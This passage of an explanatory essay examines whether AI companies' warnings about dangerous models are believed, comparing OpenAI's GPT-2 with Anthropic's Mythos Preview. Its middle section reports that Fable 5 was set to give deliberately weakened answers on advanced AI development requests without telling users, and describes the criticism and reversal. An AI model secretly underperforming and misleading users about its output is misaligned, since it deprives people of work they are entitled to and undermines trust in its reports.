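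Sacks was not persuaded. In August 2026, after leaving office, he repeated on a podcast that Anthropic's strategy was regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2026). His view is compatible with Bessent's, because Sacks was objecting to the laws Anthropic wanted, and a bank can protect itself against hackers without supporting those laws. Officials' behaviour in April shows that a well-known accusation of fear-mongering did not stop the government from responding to the company's next major warning. It is unknown whether the accusation made any officials respond more slowly.

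### What the public believes

Some observers thought Mythos had alarmed people outside the technology industry. In *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, Albergotti (2026) wrote from a conference in Washington that business leaders were talking about the model and that it had clearly frightened some of them. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy institute, argues that Mythos turned AI risk from theory into reality for many people and gave the debate "an edge of panic". The institute was worried about the consequences of believing the warning too readily.

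Neither source measured public opinion, and it is hard to find polls on whether people believe an AI company when it calls its own model dangerous. Polls about fear of AI don't measure this, because someone may fear AI and still think a company is exaggerating to make money, or may trust the company and feel reassured that it is being careful.

Without experimental evidence, any claim that GPT-2 made the general public more sceptical of later warnings is a guess. Researchers could show a large sample of people the same announcement about a withheld model, remind a random half of them about GPT-2, and then ask everyone how dangerous they think the new model is. The difference between the two halves would measure how much the old case affects belief in the new warning.

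### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic gave its critics a new argument in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with a hidden restriction. If a user asked for help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without saying so. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had disclosed the restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card.

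When users asked about hacking or biology, Fable 5 told them that a weaker model was answering. Under the hidden restriction, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's methods included changing the user's request before the model answered it and altering the model's internal workings. A programmer who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had interfered, and might spend days looking for a mistake that wasn't there.

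Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It said that enforcing its terms this way would avoid helping those most willing to break them. Security may also be a reason to hide a safeguard, because people find it harder to get round one they cannot detect. But researchers were among the people most likely to read the system card and to need the help that Anthropic had restricted.

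Some AI researchers were furious within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and described Anthropic as "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist before leaving the company, complained that the model would be made to seem less capable when researchers needed AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Jeremy Howard's criticism is especially telling because he had defended OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, even though he disliked how the company announced it. This time he said that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path". He argued that the company was using its best model for its own AI research while secretly hindering everyone else's, so AI would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over its competitors.

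Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" had greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This is one of the few documented cases in which a well-informed observer said that a company's conduct had made the accusation more believable. However, it is one person's judgement about an argument, made during a heated controversy, and nobody measured how many people changed their minds.

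Anthropic ended the secrecy by the next day. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Fable 5 would now refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and would tell the user either way. Anthropic warned that the new version might block more harmless requests while the company refined the classifiers.

The change dealt with the deception, but Anthropic kept the restriction. The AI newsletter that published *Behold Mythos!* objected to the restriction even with a notice, and asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build competing products. The restriction would make sense if Anthropic thought faster AI development was dangerous, or if it simply wanted to slow down its competitors. Anthropic could have made the first explanation more convincing by limiting its own use of the model for AI research.

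The hidden restriction showed that Anthropic was willing to mislead users about what its model was doing and to call this a safeguard. It did not show that the company had lied about Mythos Preview's hacking skills, which outside testers had largely confirmed, but people who had to take the company's word on other matters could reasonably trust it a little less.

### Do companies now offer better evidence?

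Companies gave outsiders much more evidence in 2026 than OpenAI did in 2019. Anthropic let outside groups test Mythos Preview before announcing it, which OpenAI had not done with the full GPT-2. OpenAI also let outsiders review its security during the 2026 pauses.

No public statement or document shows that the complaints about GPT-2 led Anthropic to invite outside testers. Companies may still have learned from that reaction, since some of the same people were involved, including Clark, who would have remembered the complaints.

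Other changes could explain the better evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute did not exist in 2019, so OpenAI could not have asked it to test GPT-2. The dangers of Mythos Preview are also easier to test. A model either breaks into a practice network or fails to, whereas nobody in 2019 knew how to measure the damage a convincing fake article might do. The Decoder describes testing before release and detailed system cards as normal practice between GPT-2 and Mythos, when companies used them to justify releasing models. Anthropic already had most of these methods when it decided to withhold Mythos Preview.

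The comparison with GPT-2 has continued despite better evidence. The institute had published its results on Mythos Preview by June 2026, but Marcus did not mention them in his article that month.
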